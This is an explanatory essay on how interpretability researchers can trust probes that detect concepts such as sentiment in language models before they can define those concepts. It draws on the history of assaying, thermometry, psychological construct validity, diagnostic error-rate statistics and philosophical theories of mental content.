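# Operational Tests and Constitutive Accounts of Concepts in Neural Networks

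## The difference between detecting a concept and saying what it is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Many researchers in the field look for concepts by examining the numbers a network computes for signs that it distinguishes, for example, true sentences from false ones, or friendly film reviews from hostile ones. They have workable methods for detecting concepts but no agreed account of what those methods detect. Assayers could likewise test metals long before there was an agreed account of what a metal is.

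### Gold

An assayer can test whether a ring is gold by rubbing it on a dark stone and putting nitric acid on the streak it leaves. The acid dissolves silver and copper but not gold. Metalworkers relied on this difference for centuries. Agricola's mining handbook *De re metallica* (1556) gave recipes for an "aqua valens", or strong water, that separates gold from silver. The notes to Herbert Hoover's English translation identify the liquid Agricola knew in practice as nitric acid, from its uses and its red fumes. He had probably copied some of the recipes without trying them, since they lack the ingredients for making nitric acid, but the acid used in practice still separated the metals.

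A chemist can now say what gold is in a way that nobody could in 1556, because of work on X-rays. Moseley (1913) photographed the X-ray spectra that elements emit when struck by electrons. He found that the square root of the main line's frequency rises in nearly equal steps from one element to the next, so each element can be given a whole number. His 1914 table gives platinum 78 and gold 79. This is the number of positive charges in the nucleus, now called protons (University of Oxford, *The story of Moseley and X-rays*).

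A streak of pure platinum passes for gold in the acid test because platinum also resists nitric acid. According to 911Metallurgist's *Assaying Platinum Determination Method*, platinum can also dissolve when it is alloyed with a metal that does, so the result depends on what else is in the sample. After the discovery of platinum in New Granada (roughly modern Colombia) in the early eighteenth century, people used it to adulterate gold, and the colonial authorities had to improve their methods of analysis.

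The nitric acid test for gold is an operational test, a procedure whose result people take as evidence that something is present. In this report, that something is a concept represented in a network. A constitutive account states what it is for the thing to be present, not how to detect it. For a metal to be gold, it must consist of atoms with 79 protons. An operational definition equates the thing with a test result, so "gold" would mean "metal that survives nitric acid". Operationalism, the doctrine that a scientific term means no more than the operations for applying it, recommends such definitions. Someone who defines gold this way can't say that the test is wrong about platinum, because platinum survives the acid and therefore counts as gold. To call that result an error, they need some understanding of gold that doesn't depend on the test. This understanding can be incomplete, since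 people recognised platinum as an adulterant long before Moseley's work on atomic number.

Moseley's spectra are also a test. They revealed nickel and iron in his cobalt sample, and he suggested using them for chemical analysis. A chemist can misread a spectrum, just as an assayer can misread a streak. The constitutive account is that an element is defined by its number of protons, and this is the standard for judging whether a reading from either test is mistaken.

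### Inside a network

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, which is the network's activation at that layer for a given input. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes an activation for every token at each layer, and then scores the candidates for the next token. Nearly all of these models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of a transformer as adding to a running total, so a token's activation at a given layer is its initial list of numbers plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

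A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights. For an activation *h* and a direction *w* of length one, the sum *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*h*<sub>d</sub> measures how far the point lies along the direction, which reduces the whole list to one score. Texts containing praise might score higher along some direction than texts containing complaints, even though no single number in the list tracks praise. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to directions.

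*Beyond Decodability* (2026) starts from a narrow sense of "probe" as a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a review is negative. The better the probe predicts the property on new inputs, the more decodable the property is.

### What "concept" and "feature" refer to

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something in the network and for something in the input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, collects examples from well-known papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. In the same paper they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where "features" means parts of the dogs shown in the input.

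In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) clarify this difference using the philosophy of mind's distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state or direction that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, a direction at the seventh layer could be a vehicle, with the negative sentiment of a review as its content. A researcher can locate a direction exactly but be wrong about what it represents, or have good evidence that a model represents sentiment without knowing where. Rival theories of representation disagree about what gives a vehicle one content rather than another, such as cats rather than cat-shaped things.

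The meaning of "concept" is no more settled. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. This definition is close to content, and they allow for concepts that no human has a word for. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. This makes a feature a vehicle, but it also puts the definition halfway to an operational one, since probes measure prediction and interventions measure causal relevance. They seem aware of the danger of treating these tests as a definition, since they call existing methods "operational approximations" and warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of the ways, or only part of the way, the model represents refusal.

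A teacher who says that a pupil has the concept of a prime number is using "concept" in another sense. The teacher means an ability of the whole pupil, who can pick out primes, reason with them, and see why 91 is not one. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) applies a similar idea to networks. It lists operations that the system must support, adds constraints on how the system implements them, and tests whether the constraints are met. One test checks whether removing one internal concept leaves the others undamaged. In this sense, a concept has no location in activation space, though vehicles that do have locations may help to explain the ability.

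### Four claims about a negative review

Suppose that a language model processes the sentence "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and that a probe on its activations gives the answer "negative". A researcher might offer the result in support of any of these claims:

1. Negative sentiment is decodable from the network's activations.
2. The network uses the decodable information in producing its output.
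3. Some state of the network represents negative sentiment.
4. The network has the concept of negative sentiment.

The claims grow stronger down the list, and it is easy to establish one and then write as though one had established the next.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how sentiment is represented in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models. They filled a template for a short film review with either two positive words or two negative ones, recorded the activations over the adjective, and used five methods, including a probe, to derive a sentiment direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions were similar. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction, while a random direction scored below 0.03 against all of them. They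 then took tokens from ordinary web text that scored at the extremes along the probe's direction, and the scores matched GPT-4's labels 89% of the time.

Sentiment can therefore be decoded well beyond film reviews, but word meanings alone might explain a result like this. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran published decoding studies of other properties with static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The embeddings passed the controls that the original studies had used to rule out an explanation based on word meanings alone.

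Decodability also does not show whether the model uses the information, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. Testing this requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation or an input and observing the effect. Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction while a model classified real film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from erasing the direction only at commas, where the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding clause.

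They also paired reviews of opposite sentiment and replaced the score along the direction in one with the score from the other, leaving the rest of the activation alone. In a Pythia model this swap could reverse the output:

| Direction used for the swap | Template reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to change the output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Taken from the probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
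| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

This is good evidence of use in these tasks. It also shows that a direction can work well for detecting sentiment in a network even if changing it has a fairly weak effect on what the network does with sentiment. Part of the gap between the top two rows was expected, because the procedure for fitting the first direction rewarded changes in outputs.

To claim that a state represents negative sentiment is to assign it a content. The template makes this difficult because negative words, an unfavourable verdict and a high chance that the next word is "terrible" always occur together in it, so a direction could track any of them. When the target is the verdict, the other two are nuisances, meaning properties distinct from the target that may vary with it in the data. Tigges and colleagues have evidence against the simplest reading, that the direction tracks only the connotations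 of individual words. In phrases such as "never fail" and "don't doubt it", the score over the negated word tends to start negative in the first layer and turn positive by the tenth. Along the probe's direction, it flipped in all 27 of their examples.

Suppose a sarcastic review opens "Oh wonderful, another three-hour film about a boat", and the score comes out positive. The state misrepresents the review if its content is the reviewer's attitude, but it is correct if its content is the tone of the wording. The activation is the same under both descriptions, so examining it more closely will not show which description is correct.

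Statistical dependence is not enough for representation, because a system can carry a great deal of information about something without having any state that represents it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates this with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Philosophers disagree about whether an account of representation should include the possibility of error. Jacqueline Harding includes it among her criteria, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out.

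It is also uncertain which pattern of activation carries the concept. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 221 everyday events and had a language model write up each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of audience. They then subtracted the activation for each negative text from the activation for the matching positive text. Averaged over events, the differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 across Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. For a single pair of texts, though, removing this shared direction left between 83% and 91% of the length of the difference.

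Some of that remainder presumably reflects the particular wording of each pair, but some of it varies systematically with tone. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the tone components, blind judges preferred the steered text for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the text kept the requested polarity 98.7% of the time. Whether this extra structure belongs to the representation of sentiment depends on what sentiment is. If sentiment is just polarity, good against bad, then tone is a nuisance variable and the shared direction may be the whole vehicle, but if it includes the difference between a frosty complaint and a breezy one, the shared direction is only part of the vehicle. Du and colleagues favour the broader view, but their measurements are compatible with both.

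None of these experiments does much to show that a network has the concept of negative sentiment. To show that, we would want to know what the whole system can do, such as whether it can recognise a complaint in a letter to a landlord or tell a hostile review from a warm review of a sad film. A model that sorted film reviews and failed at everything else would have at most part of the ability, and we would need a constitutive account to decide how much of it is enough for having the concept.

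The order of the claims in the list is also doubtful, because it depends in part on a constitutive account. If having a concept is an ability, a network might have the concept of negative sentiment even though no single state represents it, because the ability depends on many states together. A network might also contain a state that represents negative sentiment but lack most of the ability. Someone who thinks that having a concept consists in having the right internal representation would reject the first possibility.

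Assayers used acid to draw one conclusion, that a piece of metal was gold, and the test worked, with known exceptions, centuries before anyone knew that gold is defined by its number of protons. Interpretability researchers want to draw as many as four conclusions from their probes and interventions. Which of the four can a test support before anyone has settled what the concept is?

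## How a test can be trusted before its object is defined

One answer is that the test itself defines its object. If "negative sentiment" means a "negative" result from a certain probe, then a researcher who has the probe already has the definition, and there is no further question about what the probe really detects. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something close to this for every concept in physics.

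### Bridgman's operations

In his laboratory, Bridgman reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. All the existing gauges broke down there, so he had to invent new ones and then ask what their readings meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his philosophy partly to this problem and partly to Einstein. Before 1905, physicists had talked of distant events happening at the same moment without specifying a procedure for judging whether they did. Bridgman thought that some care about procedures would have spared them the shock of relativity. His rule was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

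For Bridgman, different operations define different concepts. Laying a ruler along a football pitch and timing a beam of light to the moon yield two concepts of length. Likewise, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer measure two quantities, and the word "temperature" has two meanings. Bridgman accepted this. If two procedures gave the same numbers wherever physicists could apply both, they could keep using one word, but he regarded the agreement as only a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

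Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that defining concepts by their measuring procedures would produce an endless supply of concepts of length and temperature, when scientists want a simple and unified account. Bridgman was partly right, though. Researchers have to find out whether two procedures measure the same thing, and someone with two different sentiment probes would be wise not to assume it at the start. A more damaging objection, already familiar from platinum and the acid test, is that a method that defines its concept can't turn out to be invalid, a point Donald Gillies made in general form in 1972. Nor could anyone use a sound thermometer to show that a cracked one is wrong if each defined its own concept of temperature. As Jalloh (2024) puts it in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, procedures that measure different quantities by definition "cannot serve as checks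 on each other".

Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and later complained that operationalism was a Frankenstein that had got away from him. Milder versions survived in psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding so that he could control for it in his experiments. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling. Uljana Feest reads such definitions as partial and temporary statements of which indicators scientists rely on. Read this way, an operational definition is just an operational test, and it leaves open what the thing is.

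### Criteria and symptoms

Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between criteria and symptoms seems to allow for misleading tests while still tying meaning to evidence. In the *Blue Book*, dictated to students in 1933–34, he considers how someone might justify saying that a man has angina, meaning an infection of the throat. One answer is that a certain bacillus is in his blood. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by that bacillus, this answer gives a criterion. Another answer is that his throat is inflamed, which is a symptom because experience has taught us that it goes along with the criterion. A symptom can mislead, and doctors use the criterion to find out when it has.

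The distinction between criterion and symptom is less stable than it sounds. Wittgenstein remarked that people asked to say which phenomenon was the criterion and which the symptom could usually answer only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. The choice matters little for throat infections. It matters more for the mind, because he held in *Philosophical Investigations* that "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria". On this view, the connection between what people feel and what they say and do is more than an observed correlation.

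Chihara and Fodor (1965), in *Operationalism and ordinary language*, charged that this was operationalism again. They found in Wittgenstein's later writings an operationalist view of language and evidence, which supported what they called "logical behaviorism", a doctrine that ties mental concepts to behaviour by logic. Such a view has trouble with new tests. Norman Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein, had argued in *Dreaming* (1959) that the criterion of having dreamt is the report a sleeper gives on waking. Physiologists had by then begun to use rapid eye movements as a sign of dreaming. On Malcolm's view, if they went on to count dreams that nobody reported, they would be introducing a new concept under an old word rather than finding out more about dreams. Bridgman had reached the same conclusion about new ways of measuring length.

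Chihara and Fodor denied that evidence must ultimately rest on a criterion. Physicists take a streak of droplets in a cloud chamber as the track of a charged particle because a theory of particles explains the streak, not because anyone has watched particles and streaks side by side or because "charged particle" means "thing that leaves streaks". Defenders of Wittgenstein can reply that a concept may have several criteria and that any of them can fail on an occasion, as when an actor groans without being in pain, so a criterion is not an operational definition. The charge of operationalism is therefore too strong if taken literally, but the reply leaves it unclear how a new test could ever show that an accepted criterion had always been a poor guide.

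### Polio and heat

Hilary Putnam thought that this happens regularly in medicine. He argued for it in "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'" (1962), a reply to Malcolm, and in "Brains and Behavior" (1963), using diseases such as polio and multiple sclerosis as examples. Doctors first know a disease by a cluster of symptoms, and when they name it, they usually suppose that the cluster has some unknown cause. Once virologists had identified the poliovirus, doctors could say that some earlier patients with all the right symptoms had had a different disease, and that some people who had barely felt ill had had polio. If "polio" had meant the symptoms, both statements would have been contradictions, and the virologists would have changed the word's meaning. Putnam thought they had made a discovery about polio. He argued similarly that pain causes groans and winces and is not a logical construction out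 of them.

In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke distinguished giving the meaning of a term from fixing its reference, which is settling what the term stands for. People can pick out heat as whatever causes a certain sensation in them. This description identifies the phenomenon, but it is not what "heat" means, since there could have been heat in a world where no creature felt anything. Physicists could then discover that heat is the motion of molecules. A researcher could similarly use a probe to pick out "the state that makes this probe answer 'negative' to these reviews", and leave for later what it is for that state to represent sentiment.

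Using signs to fix what a word refers to can go wrong if no single thing produces them. For centuries, physicians considered dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid, a disease, until they found that failing hearts, kidneys and livers can all produce it. The method can also go wrong if there are too many candidates. Chilli causes a sensation of heat too, and anyone who excludes it from "whatever causes this sensation" is relying on a prior idea of what sort of thing heat is. A word can have a definite reference before anyone can define it, but Kripke's account doesn't guarantee that a particular test picks out the thing its users had in mind.

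### True and false positives

A sceptic can turn this worry into a general objection. To call a test reliable is to make a claim about its error rates. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that test positive, and the false negative rate is the share of cases with the property that test negative. To calculate either rate, someone has to know which cases have the property, and anyone who knew that would hardly need the test.

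Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this difficulty, when it concerns quantities, the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). The lecture notes in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, which follow Chang's 2004 book of that name, explain it this way. We want to measure a quantity *X* that we can't observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). To test the law we would need values of both *X* and *Y*, but we don't have the values of *X*.

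Some cases can be sorted without a definition, which partly answers the sceptic. A doctor in 1900, for example, could recognise a plain case of polio. Interpretability researchers seem even better placed, since they often write the test sentences themselves and know which reviews are hostile. With these labels they can calculate how often a probe is right about reviews, which is enough to show that sentiment is decodable. But the labels describe the reviews, and they don't show which states of the network, if any, represent sentiment. The sceptic still needs an answer on these stronger claims about representation, and the history of science and statistics offers three worth testing.

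### Better thermometers

Chang answers by looking at how physicists resolved the difficulty in practice. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, and took an interest in fluids because fluids expanded and contracted roughly in step with it. That rough agreement gave people their first reason to trust the fluids, but they soon trusted them more than the feeling and used them to correct it. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter than in summer but are warmer in summer.

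Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water and still disagree in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and comparing each thermometer's reading with the temperature he calculated for the mixture. On a scale with 80 degrees between ice and steam, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on mercury, 33.7 on alcohol and 19.2 on water. Mercury came closest, but De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton thought the true temperatures of such mixtures were higher than De Luc's figures, René-Just Haüy's theory implied they were lower, and nobody could settle the matter without a thermometer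 they already trusted.

Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers passed, with two that were filled with air at different densities staying within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault needed no theory of heat, only the assumption that a real quantity has one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. It follows that instruments of the same type that disagree cannot all be right.

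Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration, in which investigators use a standard they know to be imperfect to build the next one. This history shows that people can find mistakes in a test, and replace it with a better one, while still badly wrong about what they are measuring. For example, several of the physicists involved thought heat was a fluid called caloric.

Comparability does not fully answer the sceptic, because it tests only consistency. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with another gas drifted from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320°C. Even if every gas thermometer had agreed perfectly with others of its own type, he could not have used comparability alone to decide which type to believe. The problem was worse at the temperatures of furnaces and kilns. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured these by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics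 preferred other methods. According to Chang, whom NYU quotes, the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". Chang therefore denies that progress in measurement means getting closer to the truth.

Isaac thinks Chang gives up too much. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan's experiments with charged oil drops led to a similar figure, although the jiggling interfered with his measurements. All the methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement did not independently prove this, but none assumed the number itself. Isaac concludes that such agreement reveals a fixed point in the world, even if the theories that describe it turn out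 to be wrong.

This argument is attractive to anyone who wants to trust a test before defining its object, but Isaac made it for numerical measurements. He explicitly excludes procedures that only sort things into categories, because he thinks the structure of a numerical scale prevents investigators from contriving agreement. Many tests for concepts in networks give a yes-or-no answer, and two such tests can agree quite often for uninteresting reasons.

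The comparison itself is also circular. Suppose a nurse checks an infrared forehead thermometer against one under the tongue. A difference between the readings counts as an error in one of them only if both are supposed to measure body temperature. Jalloh, following Eran Tal, calls this the common quantity assumption, and Tal holds that no comparison of the instruments can supply independent evidence for it. Jalloh thinks physicists can do a little better, because two quantities can be the same only if they have the same physical dimensions, such as mass or length, so a difference in dimensions would show that the assumption is false. This check can't be used for sentiment, which has no physical dimensions.

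### The network around a test

Psychologists faced the sceptic's problem with tests of attributes, such as anxiety, for which there is no accepted standard to compare the test with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

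Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. Saying that it measures proneness to anxiety is a further claim, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine more results. Scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Among four groups, patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest and those with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality score lowest. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. A theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, and that supports the anxiety interpretation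 even though none of the comparisons is the standard for judging the test.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. With such a network, researchers can come to trust a test over the standard that first justified it. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was first accepted because its scores tended to match teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, a psychologist whose test gave a child an IQ of 135 would keep the score even if three teachers called the child stupid, and would look for whatever was interfering with the child's schoolwork or the teachers' judgment. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the thermometer, which was first accepted because it agreed with the sense of touch and was later trusted over it.

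When a prediction fails, any of the assumptions behind it may be wrong, and the investigator has to decide whether to blame the test or the theory. This is uncomfortable but not viciously circular, because the investigator can have good reason to blame the test if the theory has varied support elsewhere, or the theory if the test has a long record of success. Investigators can therefore learn about a test's errors gradually as they sort true positives from false ones, so the sceptic is wrong to think they must do the sorting first.

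Cronbach and Meehl's method does need a theory, however. They hold that the theory's network of laws defines the construct implicitly, and that we will be able to say what anxiety is when we know all the laws that involve it. Their method therefore starts with a sketch of a constitutive account and fills it in as evidence for the test accumulates. If the sketch is thin, two different constructs may fit it equally well, as anxiety and ambition did when sweating was all anyone knew about.

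They also observe that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form as *M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*, where a measurement *M* on a set of models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, supports an inference *I*. For a sentiment probe, inferring that sentiment is decodable requires little beyond a fair sample of new reviews. Inferring that a state represents sentiment requires further assumptions about what representing involves, so the probe can be valid for the first inference but not the second.

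Denny Borsboom has argued since the early 2000s that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. He thinks nomological networks are the wrong basis for validity. A network gives a term a meaning, but few psychological terms, if any, have a network rich enough to single out one thing. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's network approach for testing language models, partly because it is easy to run one model on many tasks, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs. He also thinks Borsboom asks for too much, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute.

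Freiesleben's choice is reasonable for claims about what a whole model can do, including the claim that a network has the concept of negative sentiment, at least if having a concept is an ability. But someone who claims that a particular state represents sentiment is claiming that something inside the network exists and has effects, and needs the kind of evidence that Borsboom demands. In any case, few have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice even where it plainly applies. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that psychologists widely use the term "construct validity" but seldom quantify it with a nomological network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

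### Error rates without a gold standard

Statisticians can sometimes calculate the error rates of tests without knowing the right answer for any of the cases tested. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two tests and two populations.

Give both tests to everyone in the sample from each population. People fall into four groups: positive on both tests, negative on both, or positive on only one or the other. The four shares add up to 1, so each population yields three independent numbers, and two populations yield six. There are also six unknowns, namely the prevalence of the disease in each population and the false positive and false negative rates of each test. Call the prevalence in one population *θ*, the false positive rates *α*₁ and *α*₂, and the false negative rates *β*₁ and *β*₂. The share of people who test positive on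 both is then

*θ*(1 − *β*₁)(1 − *β*₂) + (1 − *θ*)*α*₁*α*₂.

The first part counts sick people who test positive on both tests, and the second counts healthy people who falsely test positive on both. Similar formulas hold for the other groups, and one can solve the six equations for the six unknowns.

Hui and Walter applied this to two tuberculosis tests, the standard Mantoux and the newer Tine, using results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. A separate analysis of 362 patients whose bacterial cultures had shown tuberculosis gave similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

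The calculation depends on three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors must be independent given the patient's true state. This independence means that if you already knew whether an animal was infected, the result of one test would not change what you expected from the other (*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*).

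Even then the equations have two solutions. They differ by swapping the sick and the healthy, so a test that is good in one solution is bad in the other. Hui and Walter choose between them by assuming that the standard test is of some practical use, a modest assumption that does not come from the data.

Independence is harder to secure. Hui and Walter suggest that it is reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Yet both tests in their example are skin tests, in which a doctor looks for a hardened swelling on the arm after 48 hours. Anything besides tuberculosis that makes the skin react would tend to turn both tests positive, and the method would treat those shared mistakes as correct results. The comparison with bacterial cultures would not reveal these false positives, because it covers only patients who had the disease. *Application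 of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, is more careful, using a statistical model that allows for shared errors because two of its four tests measure the same biological process.

With three tests, one population is enough, and a simplified case shows what agreement can and cannot establish. Suppose that three tests each give a yes or a no, that their errors are independent, and that any two of them agree 82% of the time. Suppose also that they are equally accurate, and no more likely to err in one direction than in the other. Two tests agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each has accuracy *p*,

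*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.82.

The solutions are 0.9 and 0.1, which again sum to 1. If the tests are better than chance, each is 90% accurate, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

Now suppose that all three tests track a nuisance. They are meant to detect whether a review gives an unfavourable verdict, but they respond to the presence of negative words, and the two match in 80% of reviews. Each test is 90% accurate about the words, so any two still agree 82% of the time. A test gets the verdict right if it is right about the words and the words match the verdict, or if it is wrong about the words and they don't match. Its accuracy for the concept is therefore

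0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

More data from the same three tests will not expose the error. All three give the same answer 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³) whether they track the verdict or the words, and every other pattern of results is also equally likely either way, provided that negative words are as common as unfavourable verdicts would have been. Testing a second population does not help either if the tests detect negative words equally well in both. The agreement is good evidence that the results have a common cause, but it does not identify that cause. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about four tests and a psychiatrist whose results all correlate, where the proper conclusion is that they "all assess some common factor".

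Whether the tests' errors are independent depends on what the tests are meant to detect. The three tests have independent errors as tests for negative words, but not as tests for the verdict. Each test is 74% accurate on the verdict, so if the errors were independent, two tests would agree 61.5% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). They agree 82% of the time because negative words mislead them together. A researcher who assumes that the errors are independent given the verdict has therefore already assumed that the tests are not all following something else.

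Adding a better test can make matters look worse. A fourth test that actually tracks the verdict, with 90% accuracy and errors unrelated to anything else, would agree with each of the other three only 69% of the time. Estimating accuracy from the pattern of agreement among all four tests gives the figures in the last column.

| | Accuracy for negative words | Accuracy for the verdict | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
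|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the original three tests | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| The new test | 74% | 90% | 74% |

The estimates are correct for negative words, but anyone who takes them as estimates for the verdict will reject the best of the four tests.

Reviews whose wording conflicts with their verdict would help, such as savage reviews in cheerful language and warm reviews of harrowing films. On those reviews, the original tests are right about the verdict only 10% of the time, while the new one is still right 90% of the time. To collect them, a researcher has to suspect that negative words in particular are skewing the original tests, and be able to recognise an unfavourable verdict without those words. This requires some idea of sentiment that did not come from the three tests, though much less than a definition.

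## Rival accounts of what it is for a network to represent a concept

A researcher who wants to know whether several agreeing tests are all wrong needs an idea of the concept that doesn't come from those tests. Philosophers have tried to provide one with theories of what makes any internal state represent one thing rather than another. These theories disagree, and a single imagined case shows most of their disagreements.

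A hypothetical network writes captions for photographs from a garden camera. Researchers test 1,000 photographs and find a direction at one layer along which the 100 dogs score high, as do 30 foxes photographed in poor light. The other photographs, which show 70 foxes in daylight and 800 cats, hedgehogs and empty lawns, score low. The network is wrong about the 30 foxes if the direction represents dogs, but it has made no mistake if the direction represents a category that includes foxes in poor light.

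### Causes

On an informational account, a state represents whatever it carries information about. In this sample, 100 of the 130 high-scoring pictures (77%) show a dog, and all 130 show either a dog or a fox in poor light. A high score is therefore a more reliable sign of "a dog or a fox in poor light" than of "a dog", so on the simplest informational account, the direction represents "a dog or a fox in poor light".

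The same thing would happen with any mistake. If the wrong animal raised the score, the direction would represent that animal too, so the case would no longer count as a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "dog or fox in poor light". Defining gold as metal that survives nitric acid creates the same problem, because platinum survives it too. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of a horse that sets off the "dog" state in poor light. They add that even a clear view of a dog leaves too many candidates for what the state represents. The dog reflects light, the light produces a pattern of pixels, and the pixels raise the score, so the light and the pixels cause the score as much as the dog does.

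Some unwanted causes don't involve a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs without believing anything false. A picture of an empty kennel might similarly raise the score. A theory of content has to exclude kennels as well as foxes, and it can't exclude kennels by calling them errors.

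Counting only causes in good light assumes that the direction is supposed to represent dogs, because "good light" here means light in which the network can tell dogs from foxes. If the direction represented both dogs and foxes, dusk would be the good condition, and the 70 daylight foxes would be the mistakes.

Fodor proposed his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He held that mistakes depend on correct responses, but correct responses don't depend on mistakes. *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), a set of reading notes, gives the example of shrews that sometimes make people think "mouse". Shrews wouldn't do this if mice didn't, but mice would still do it if shrews didn't. Likewise, the direction represents dogs if foxes raise the score only because dogs do, and dogs would raise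 it whether or not foxes did.

A researcher could try to check this by retraining the network until dim foxes no longer scored high and seeing whether dogs still did. That would be easy enough, but the reverse test is harder to interpret because the result depends on how the network stops giving dogs high scores. If it lost its sensitivity to their outline, dim foxes would presumably stop scoring high too. If it instead learnt to lower the score whenever it detected a collar, the foxes would still score high. Fodor needs a reason to count only the first as the right way to break the connection between dogs and high scores.

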